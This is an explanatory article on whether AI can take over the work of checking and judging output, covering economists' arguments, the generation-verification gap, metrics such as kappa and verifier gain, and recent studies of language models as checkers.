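# Whether AI can automate verification and judgement

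## What checking and judging mean, and why people expect to keep that work

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce text, computer code, mathematical proofs and analysis for far less than a person would charge. Some of this output is wrong, and some is correct but useless, so a person or a machine has to check it and decide what is worth using. Many economists and software engineers expect people to keep doing this work after handing the rest to AI.

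Set out as an argument, the expectation goes like this:

1. AI makes it cheap to produce answers, programs, designs and plans.
2. That output needs checking before anyone can rely on it.
3. People check better than AI does.
4. So human work will move from producing to checking.

Few people dispute that AI is making work easier to produce. In *Own the Outer Loop*, the software engineer Addy Osmani cites a 2026 survey by the company Sonar in which AI had written, or significantly helped to write, 42% of the code that programmers added to their projects. Few dispute that the work needs checking, either. The expectation that people will keep doing the checking therefore depends mostly on the claim that they check better than AI. Those who hold the expectation often leave that claim unstated, perhaps because until recently it was too obvious to mention.

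### Who holds the expectation and who doubts it

Economists made a version of this argument well before chatbots. In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), on the blog Digitopoly, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treated machine learning as a way of making prediction cheap. When a good gets cheaper, people want more of its complements, the things they use alongside it, and the three economists took human judgement to be the complement of prediction. In their medical example, a machine may predict which treatment will work, but doctor and patient still have to discuss how the patient feels about the risks and side effects. Cheaper prediction means more diagnoses, and so more of those conversations.

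Agrawal still holds this view. He told an interviewer in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. The formal papers support a weaker conclusion. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the three economists showed that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgement and lowers the return to others. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), the only kind of judgement that always gains is the ability to spot opportunities to start or improve something.

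Other economists base their case on the limits of the models. Nikos Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, compares them to the statistical models economists use for forecasting, which extend past patterns and do badly when the future breaks with the past. He concludes that such limits will probably preserve a role for human judgement. Soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne argued in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* that AI does best where people know what to optimise, such as the score in a video game, and that it is unclear what to optimise when the aim is something entirely new. Arguments about what models cannot do become outdated quickly. The same article suggested that language models might already be near the limit of their abilities, and they were not. The point about optimising has held up better because making models more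 capable does not by itself settle what people's goals should be.

Programmers expect to keep this work because of their daily experience. In a 2025 talk, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that AI generates, people verify, and verification is the bottleneck, as paraphrased by the blogger lennxa in *karpathy software 3.0 talk*. By 2026, according to Dubach in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy had shifted the human role to the higher-level work of taste, specification and oversight. Nils Gilman (2026), in *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI*, applies the idea to workers in general and expects the most prized to be those who can find what is meaningful among a large number of outputs.

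So far, practice has matched this expectation. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) is a study of teams that run AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In it, 74% of those surveyed relied on people to check the output, while 52% used a model judge, an AI model that grades the work. These figures don't measure whether people checked the output better than the models did.

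The software engineer Philip Su (2026), in *“Taste” Will Not Save You*, thinks people keep changing which skill they expect AI not to replace. Two years earlier, commentators had named "prompt engineering", skill at wording instructions for AI, as the durable profession, but it then stopped being necessary. Taste came next. Su objects that many people use the word for whatever AI cannot do yet, which makes the claim that AI lacks taste true by definition and useless as a forecast. If taste instead means knowing what the public will love, he thinks hardly anyone has more of it than AI. Su grants that a few people do, but they are too few to support an expectation about most workers.

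Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, accept that human checking is the bottleneck but think this arrangement is unstable, partly because AI agents are acquiring the judgement that Agrawal and colleagues reserve for people. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, wrote in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that if he had to choose today between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" take the systems. On that view, people may keep the top jobs, but there are few of them. Three economists, whose new book Owens (2026) discusses in *Take the messy job*, think the messiest jobs are safer than the hardest ones.

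### Generation, verification and judgement

Some of this disagreement comes from people using the same words for different work. Generation means producing a candidate, such as an answer, proof, program, design or plan. Verification means deciding whether a candidate meets a standard that someone can state. Judgement means deciding which candidate is better, or whether any is worth pursuing, when nobody has fully stated the standard.

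Suppose a hospital wants software to plan its nurses' shifts. Writing the program is generation. Checking whether a plan ever puts one nurse on two wards at once is verification. Deciding whether the nurses need a fairer plan or a more predictable one is judgement. The hospital can turn some of that judgement into verification by writing down a rule, such as "no more than four night shifts a month". A rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring work, does the same on a larger scale.

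*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of "judgement". One is setting preferences, which means knowing what to want and what counts as success, as Agrawal's patient does. The other is skill at evaluating output, which Karpathy's programmers use. An argument for a human role in one is not an argument for a human role in the other. For example, the nurses may be the only people who can say what they want from a plan, even if software is better than they are at telling which of two plans delivers it.

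### When checking is easier than producing, and when it is harder

People who are confident in human checkers usually argue that checking is easier than doing. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the more extreme example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Finding the primes from the product alone is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

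Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check within the same kind of limit. For a sudoku of any size, the question is whether a solution exists, and the evidence is the completed grid. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P (P ≠ NP), which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

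NP contains, by definition, only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. So P ≠ NP means that, among those problems, finding an answer can be harder than checking it. It gives no reason to think that checking is easy in general, though people often treat it as if it did. For example, a program halts if it finishes instead of running forever. No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts, even though anyone can write one that does, such as a single line that prints a word.

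One practical reply is that nobody has to accept every possible program. A client who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for a plainer one, or for a proof to go with it. I think this is mostly right, and we can see why from the prime numbers.

How hard a claim is to check depends a good deal on the evidence provided with it. There is no known practical way to check from the 2,000-digit product alone that it has exactly two prime factors, but the check is trivial when the two factors are supplied.

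The reply fails when the client is confident but wrong, because a hidden flaw gives no sign that the work needs to be sent back. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, AI safety researcher Jan Leike defends the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, using software bugs as an example. Once a second model has pointed to a possible bug, a person can confirm it far more easily than find it. That is true, but confirming a fault is different from confirming that there are none. Someone vouching for a 200-step argument has to establish that every step holds, whereas a critic only has to find one bad step.

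Some tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. In Wei's example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that checking is normally hard. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guesses that most of the things in the house, such as a keyboard, a carpet and a refrigerator, are worse than they need to be in ways that buyers would pay to fix but don't notice, so manufacturers have little reason to improve them. Wentworth expects the same of work that people delegate to AI. The obvious reply is that noticing a refrigerator's faults is still easier than building a better refrigerator,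 and that this is enough to make buying one sensible.

The importance of that answer changes when AI makes production much faster. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write and one hour to check, so checking is one-eleventh of the work. If AI writes the report in a minute, checking becomes nearly all of the work, though it still takes only an hour. What matters then is how hard checking is in itself, and Wentworth's refrigerator example is relevant to that question. The report example also shows that human work can "move to checking" while falling from eleven hours to one, unless people order many more reports.

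Wei also argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. This claim, which Wei calls "verifier's law", complicates the expectation that people will keep the work of checking and judging. The mechanism is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed. It works best when people agree on what a good solution is, and when the check is fast, runs on many solutions at once, tracks quality closely and measures degrees of success. Developers can also make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or a set of tests. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks. This is weaker than it sounds, because researchers choose benchmarks that are easy to score. But the mechanism is sound, and Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), also relies on it in saying that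 a developer can optimise directly for a verifiable task.

Checking is a task like any other, so a developer can train AI to do it when there is plenty of work that people have reliably marked as good or bad. That leaves people with the checking that is slow or contested, or that nobody knows how to score.

### Three kinds of gap, and a common confusion

A language model may itself be better at checking than at producing, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. A factual gap is the difference between recall and recognition. For example, a model may fail on "What is the capital of France?" but answer correctly when asked whether Paris is the capital. A computational gap exists when finding a solution takes a search but checking it doesn't, as in sudoku. People have an aesthetic gap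 when they can recognise great prose but can't write it, and models show something similar when they prefer a stronger model's output to their own.

Researchers can measure factual and computational gaps against ground truth, the label they score a checker against, such as a known answer or a test result. Aesthetic quality is hard to measure this way. Judgement, unlike verification, is mostly about aesthetic quality, so evidence is most limited for the role that many people now assign to humans.

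None of these gaps measures how AI compares with people. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems and correctly classifies 80 of 100 proposed solutions. Subtracting gives a generation-verification gap of 30 points, however well people do at the same tasks. The human checking advantage is 10 points if people classify 90 of those solutions correctly, and minus 10 if they classify 70 correctly.

The confusion matters because the claim that checking is easier than producing is at least as good a reason to give the checking to AI as to keep people doing it. A model that checks better than it generates can catch some of its own mistakes before a person sees them, which weakens the case for a human role. A model that is equally good at checking and generating doesn't strengthen that case, since it may be excellent at both.

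### How to score a checker

Comparing human and AI checkers requires measures that a lazy checker can't exploit. The false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that a checker accepts. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

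Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, supplies a case to work through. The published scores of one AI grader on 200 proofs imply these counts:

| | Experts passed | Experts failed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader passed | 52 | 20 | 72 |
| Grader failed | 5 | 123 | 128 |
| Total | 57 | 143 | 200 |

The grader passed 20 of the 143 bad proofs, a false positive rate of 14%. Of the 72 proofs it passed, 52 were good, a precision of 72%. It agreed with the experts on 175 of the 200 proofs, or 87.5%.

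That last number looks better than it is, because most of the proofs were bad. A "grader" that failed everything without reading would agree with the experts 71.5% of the time. Its false positive rate would even be a perfect zero. Kappa removes this advantage:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their pass rates but chose which proofs to pass at random. The AI grader passed 36% of the proofs and the experts passed 28.5%. By chance, they would both pass a fraction 0.36 × 0.285 ≈ 0.10 of the proofs and both fail 0.64 × 0.715 ≈ 0.46, so pₑ ≈ 0.56. This gives κ = (0.875 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.72. For the grader that fails everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.715, so kappa is 0.

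Kappa does not distinguish between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judging answers to legal questions agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time, and its kappa works out at about 0.74. Both figures are close to the proof grader's. But this judge accepted only about 3% of the wrong answers, with a precision near 99%, and made nearly all its mistakes by rejecting answers that people thought correct. That makes it much safer than the proof grader for checking software that runs a hospital ward, though it might reject the one good idea in a first look through a thousand rough ones.

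Precision also depends on the share of candidates that are correct. Suppose the proof grader kept its error rates but only 5% of the incoming proofs were sound. Its precision would drop from 72% to about 26%, so roughly three in four of the proofs it passed would be wrong. When candidates are easy to generate, a checker can face a very large number of bad ones, and respectable scores on a balanced test may not make it much use in that situation.

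All of these measures assume the experts' labels are correct. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several people independently graded AI answers to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same grade 56% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. Some of the disagreement arose because a second grader did not know that a result the model cited really exists. When an AI checker and an expert disagree on material like this, it isn't safe to assume the expert is right.

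### What a lasting human role would need

People will keep the work of checking only as long as they do it better than AI, do it more cheaply, or give verdicts that count because they come from people.

Human checkers could improve on AI checking by catching mistakes that AI misses, even if they missed many others and did worse than AI when working alone. But they may still lose the work, because people will delegate some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them, as Agrawal and colleagues showed.

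Checking usually costs much more when a person does it than when AI does. The AI grader in the worked example cost Grayzel about a sixth of a cent per proof. A person is likely to be cheaper only if they already have the information the check requires, such as a nurse who knows that two colleagues can't work together, or a customer who knows what the order was for.

The value of a verdict may also have little to do with accuracy. AI Engineer (2026), in a summary of a talk by Osmani, distinguishes tests and other checks, which provide evidence about the work, from a verdict, which assigns responsibility for it. Someone has to decide what the evidence warrants and answer for that decision. Similarly, even if a model could predict with perfect accuracy whether Agrawal's patient would agree to the operation, the surgeon would still have to ask.

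## How the gap between solving and checking is measured

Researchers measure how well a model checks work by giving it solutions that they have already marked as right or wrong. Nearly everyone in the field uses some version of this method, but some conclude that models check better than they solve and others conclude the reverse, partly because they count different things.

### The basic experiment

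1. One model, the solver, attempts a set of problems to which the researchers have the answers. The share it gets right is its solver accuracy.
2. The same model or another one, the checker, receives each problem with a solution, but not the answer. It usually writes out some reasoning before labelling the solution correct or incorrect.
3. The researchers compare these labels with ground truth.

This comparison produces two rates: the share of right solutions that the checker accepts, and the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, called the false positive rate. Neither means much alone, because a checker can get a perfect score on the first by accepting everything or on the second by rejecting everything. Many studies therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. A checker that accepts everything scores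 50% on this measure, the same as one expected to result from random guessing.

Someone who guesses the answers to competition problems will get almost none right, but guessing whether solutions are correct will be right about half the time. So a model that solves 40% of the problems and labels 60% of the solutions correctly may be a decent solver and a poor checker.

### Verifier gain and the limit on trying again

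Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, avoid comparing these two scores. They ask how much a checker improves the answers that a user ends up with, and call the improvement verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision depends on the solver as well as the checker:

precision = s × t / (s × t + (1 − s) × f)

Here s is solver accuracy, t is the share of right solutions the checker accepts, and f is its false positive rate. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. The table shows how it would judge 100 solutions from solvers of different accuracy.

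| Solver accuracy | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Precision | Verifier gain | Labels that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9 | 27 | 25% | 15 points | 72% |
| 60% | 54 | 12 | 82% | 22 points | 82% |
| 90% | 81 | 3 | 96% | 6 points | 88% |

This checker is three times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one, so its approval triples the odds that a solution is right. If 60% of solutions are right, the odds rise from 3 to 2 to 9 to 2, or about 82%. On hard problems, where 10% are right, they rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, or 25%. The gain on hard problems is 15 points, not much less than the 22 points in the first case, but the result is far less useful because three of every four accepted solutions are wrong.

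If the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, the checker's precision limits how likely that answer is to be right. A long run of rejections doesn't make the next accepted answer any better. At 10% solver accuracy, the accepted answer has a 25% chance of being right, whether it was the second attempt or the two-hundredth. Only a checker with a false positive rate of zero removes this limit, because any answer it accepts is right and the user just has to wait for one.

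Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain by pairing 12 solvers with 12 checkers and allowing up to ten attempts at each problem. The measure predicted how much the answers improved, and it did so better for ten attempts than for three.

But when problems differ in difficulty, the formula overestimates the benefit of unlimited retrying. Suppose the solver with 60% accuracy always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. On a single pass, 82% of the accepted answers are right, as before. If the solver keeps trying, the checker eventually accepts a wrong answer to each of the 40, and the final score is 60%, the same as without the checker. Lu and colleagues rule out this extreme case by assuming that the solver has some chance of solving each problem, but if that chance is 1%, the checker raises it only to about 3%.

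Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already found something similar in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. There was some hope at the time that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by retrying until its work passed a check. They tested this on short programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task came with tests that ran the program on sample inputs, and these served as the check. A much larger set of tests for the same tasks served as ground truth.

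One task asked for a program that picks out the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more incorrect programs that passed the tests. For some of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than the share that GPT-4o, then a leading model, got right on its first attempt, so they could not match GPT-4o's accuracy however many times they retried.

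Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm a wrong program can do. When a correct program earned one point and a wrong one lost four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test, even with no penalty for making more attempts. The risk of accepting a wrong program rose with more attempts, because a model solved the easy tasks in the first few and then had only the hard ones left. How quickly the risk rose varied a lot between models, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

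The models in that study are old, and its original tests were limited. Model checkers have improved since then. For example, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results in coding, robotics and medicine from a method that uses finer-grained scores, repeats the evaluation and splits up the criteria. A better checker raises the cap, but the same arithmetic applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

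### Which checkers and which tasks gain most

Lu and colleagues studied 37 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, all of which anyone can download. The models ranged from half a billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The main results come from 21 of these models, which had gone through post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

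Lu and colleagues used nine benchmarks. Two cover mathematics, with school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (AIME). Four test knowledge, with questions on common sense (CSQA), questions on graduate-level science (GPQA), and exam questions in science and social science (two parts of MMLU). Lu and colleagues generated the other three: sudokus, 4×4 matrix multiplications, and 3SAT puzzles, in which the solver has to satisfy all of a set of logical conditions.

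Each model checked its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. Checking across families produced the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. Models that were better at solving also labelled more solutions correctly overall, but they weren't more useful for checking their own. They accepted wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family more often than weaker solvers did, while their false positive rate on other families' answers was slightly lower.

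The two strongest model families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models had already checked their work while solving. The researchers found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, so this evidence is only suggestive. A good solver also has less to gain from checking. If it is already 95% accurate, even a perfect checker can add only five percentage points.

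Lu and colleagues compared the text of different models' solutions and found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose work more closely resembled their own. Model family is only a rough guide to this similarity. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so some "cross-family" pairs are closely related.

Sudoku, 3SAT and the two mathematics benchmarks gained most. The knowledge questions and the multiplication of number grids gained less. This fits Davidson and colleagues' distinction between computational and factual gaps, since checking an answer about chemistry takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Multiplying grids is computation too, but when the grids are this small, there is little way to check the result except to redo the multiplication.

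I think the sudoku result is a weak test of the computational gap between solving and checking, because only 12 of the 81 cells were blank and puzzles like that take very little searching.

### Why studies disagree about which is harder

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models check advanced mathematics more accurately than they produce it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps across 200 solutions, and judged 58% of the steps correct. A step counted as correct only if it was true, was properly justified and did not rely on an earlier mistake.

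Pandit and colleagues had each of the three models check its own solutions. For each solution, they compared the share of steps the model had got right with the share it labelled correctly. The second share was higher for all three models on all but a few problems.

This is a low bar. A checker that accepts every step matches the solver's accuracy, because it labels correctly exactly the steps the solver got right. To score higher, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 did this even though it labelled the overwhelming majority of steps as correct.

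*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, reaches the opposite conclusion. It finds that models are often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same tasks in multiple-choice reasoning, program writing and multi-step problems. They accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and they miss small errors in nearly correct solutions.

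Both results can be true, and arithmetic may explain some of the conflict. In the last row of the table above, the solver is right 90% of the time and the checker's labels are right 88% of the time. By that measure the model is worse at checking than at solving, yet using the checker raises accuracy from 90% to 96%. In the first row, the same checker scores 72% against the solver's 10%, but most of the answers it accepts are wrong. Whether checking scores higher than solving therefore depends heavily on how hard the problems are for the solver, and it's a poor guide to whether the checker is worth using.

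The measured gap also depends on whether steps or whole solutions are counted. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right from start to finish. Someone who rejected all 72 without reading them would judge 94% of them correctly, and would seem far better at checking than the model was at solving.

The tasks also differ in ways that could favour one result or the other. A multiple-choice question, unlike a proof, lists the right answer among the options, so the solver only has to recognise it. That leaves little room for checking to be easier than solving. Under the strict marking in *Hard2Verify*, one mistake can make many later steps wrong, so a checker that spots it may get credit for all of them. A checker gets no such extra credit for finding a small error in an otherwise sound solution.

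The choice of models probably matters too. The self-checking comparison in *Hard2Verify* included the two best step-checkers of the 29 that Pandit and colleagues tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had balanced accuracies of 87% and 83% on individual steps. GPT-4.1 had 56%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The weakest checkers accepted nearly every step.

Pandit and colleagues take the self-checking result as a hopeful sign that checkers may not need to be as powerful as the best solvers. But their ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems, and they suggest that a checker may need a certain level of that ability. In both papers, models tend to accept work they should reject, which is the worse fault when someone relies on whatever the checker accepts.

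### Harder problems and better solvers

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a checker's two rates, which were held constant in the worked example, depend on what it is checking. The study used 15 models as both solvers and checkers on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. It rated each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. Where possible, the checkers judged four right and four wrong solutions to each problem, so that the solutions to easy problems would not be mostly right.

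As problems got harder, checkers rejected more of the correct solutions, but their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. This seems to be because a checker often works out its own answer and compares the two, and its own answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39% of the cases where a checker rejected a correct solution to a hard problem. If the checker in the table accepted only 60% of correct solutions to the hard problems, its precision on them would fall from 25% to 18%.

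The solver's strength had a larger effect on whether checkers caught mistakes. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a small Llama model but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models make errors that are easy to see, such as contradicting themselves or getting basic arithmetic wrong. A strong model's wrong solution is more likely to be consistent, with later steps that follow from an early oversight.

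We can put these figures into the precision formula. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts every right solution. If the checker rejects 68% of the wrong ones, precision is 82%. If it rejects 17%, precision is 64%, only four points above the solver's 60%.

This suggests another explanation for part of what Lu and colleagues found. A strong model checking its own work is checking a strong solver, while the other families it checks include many weaker solvers, whose errors are easier to catch and whose accuracy has more room to improve. *Hard2Verify* hints at the same explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so favouring itself can't fully explain Gemini's result.

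A better checker helps most on problems of medium difficulty, where Zhou and colleagues found that checking improved steadily with the checker's ability to solve problems. Balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% on hard mathematics problems, and better solvers were hardly better at checking hard problems in the other two areas.

The results are more encouraging for anyone hoping to save money with a weaker solver. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B initially scored 10.3 points below the larger Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered the solutions of both, the difference shrank to 2.5 points. But for the strongest solvers, filtering added at most about ten points, whether the checker was GPT-4o or a much smaller model.

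### How much the instructions matter

Newer models are better checkers, but their scores still depend heavily on the prompt. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 77% for Qwen3.5-35B to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the prompt could affect scores more than changing the model. Telling GPT-5.2 to grade strictly, step by step, lowered its score by 27 points because it then rejected many correct proofs.

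Naik and colleagues also looked at how checkers accept bad proofs. Sometimes the model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, or filled a gap with its own argument and then passed the proof as though that argument had been there. One of their prompts uses this gap-filling by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject the original if the repair was more than trivial.

No single prompt caught everything, so the final version used eight different prompts across 12 calls to the model and accepted a proof if at least eight of the calls did. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored without the combined prompts.

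Asking the same question repeatedly may help much less. When Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote among up to 16 quick answers from one small model, the result was hardly better than a single answer. Letting that model reason for longer before answering helped considerably.

A low checking score may reflect poor instructions or too little time to reason. In *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, models checked more accurately when they had explicit criteria. Solvers can also benefit from better prompts, so a fair comparison would put similar effort into both.

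### The Generative AI Paradox

The idea that models can produce work they can't properly assess is older than most of these experiments. West, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Generative AI Paradox* that generative models learn to produce expert-like work without needing to understand it, whereas people usually need to understand a kind of work before they can do it well. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends building a house spent years sketching designs, but then answered that the story mentioned only one design.

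West and colleagues' claim holds for a task if a person who produces work as good as the model's would be expected to do clearly better than the model on a test of understanding. The model doesn't have to score lower on understanding than on generation. In the terms used here, they were arguing that there is a human checking advantage when people and models have equal generating skill.

One study tested understanding by asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and crowd workers to pick the right response from a list, and by asking questions about text that the models had written. The prediction was that models would do better than people at producing responses but worse at choosing them. In the first test, this pattern appeared in 10 of 13 language datasets for at least one of the models, and in 7 for both. In a news summarisation task, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the alternatives were obviously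 wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people's accuracy stayed high.

The comparison set a stricter standard for choosing a response than for producing one. A model could produce any response that the human judges found acceptable, but it had to choose the one that the researchers counted as correct. People faced the same difference, so it can't easily explain why they did better than the models at choosing.

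GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, so these results can't show that people still have the advantage. But West and colleagues gave people and models the same choices and scored them both, which allows a direct comparison that the newer experiments don't. Lu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues had no human checkers to compare with their models, and in *Hard2Verify* the human experts supplied the ground truth.

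## Whether the gap lasts as models are trained

The experiments above tested finished models, so they don't show whether a gap between solving and checking is inherent to the task, and will appear in every future model, or is a stage that models pass through in training. The evidence mostly suggests that it is a stage, although some tasks allow a larger gap than others.

### Models recognise facts before they can recall them

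Davidson and colleagues tracked the gap through training by teaching models newly invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They used AI to invent 25 facts in each of six categories, including politics, medicine and religion, and to word each fact in ten ways. They then trained two models from each of four open families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on these sentences, a small one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and a larger one with 11 to 14 billion.

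In the generation test, the models had to name the cure. In the verification test, they were given a right or wrong cure and had to say whether it was correct. Their verification answers were scored by balanced accuracy. The models never saw either kind of question in training.

In the first phase, the models trained on the sentences repeatedly until they had learned the facts. In all four families and at both sizes, the models went through a period when they could recognise the right cure well above chance but almost never name it. With more training, generation usually caught up, though the smaller Phi-4 kept a gap throughout. Training loss, the measure of error that developers watch, could fall steadily the whole time without showing the gap.

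Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to name the cure collapsed, while their ability to check a proposed cure declined more slowly and levelled off higher, so the gap reopened. Larger models kept more of their checking ability, as did models trained for longer on the original facts.

In the last phase, the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The training text included no statement that the old answer was now wrong. Such a model will give the current answer when asked but will also approve a document that contains the outdated one. News reports rarely list the earlier statements they replace, so this fault could be common.

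Nobody outside the companies can control what frontier models learn from, so for those Davidson and colleagues relied on facts that people write about more or less often. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, and found three regimes:

1. With too little data, a model can neither produce the fact nor check it.
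2. With more data, it can check the fact but not reliably produce it.
3. With enough data, it can do both.

Recent events were more likely than old ones to be in the third regime, and closing prices reached it for earlier years than basketball scores did. Lottery numbers never fully reached it. The subjects are not directly comparable, since share prices drift from day to day and lottery numbers follow no pattern, but the trend over the years also appeared within subjects.

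Checking is most useful in the second regime. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but when checking scores it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model will accept only the right score 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither.

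Letting the models reason for longer did not close the gap. Smaller versions of the same models had larger gaps, and they were better at accepting true statements than at rejecting false ones. There were also slight signs of the problem with facts that change over time. When asked about a position in the weekly music charts, models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that position a week earlier or later.

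These were all simple facts, and in the controlled experiments the models learned them after their main training. The results provide little evidence about tasks that require reasoning.

### What happened as models grew

For reasoning tasks, the early evidence comes from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. They sampled 128 answers to each problem from a model, had the same model score them, and kept those with high scores. Their gap is much the same as the verifier gain described earlier. They also calculated a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room that was left for it:

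relative gap = (accuracy of kept answers − accuracy of all answers) / (100% − accuracy of all answers)

A model that goes from 60% to 70% has a gap of 10 points and a relative gap of 25%. One that goes from 90% to 95% has a gap of 5 points, but a relative gap of 50%.

With some ways of asking for a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This means larger models removed a larger share of their remaining errors. The absolute gap, the number of points gained, showed no such trend. The smallest models gained almost nothing from checking themselves.

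The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions, it was under one point for Qwen-2 models of every size, including one that answered 41% of the questions correctly. Only the largest models had a real gap on small sudokus, even though checking one ought to be much easier than solving it. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 9% of the puzzles, but about 26% of the solutions it kept after checking were right.

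The trivia result seems to contradict Davidson and colleagues, who found large gaps on facts. The results probably differ because Song and colleagues had models choose among their own answers. Being able to recognise the right name when someone else supplies it doesn't help a model that never generates that name. The wrong answers it does generate are also ones it already rates as plausible.

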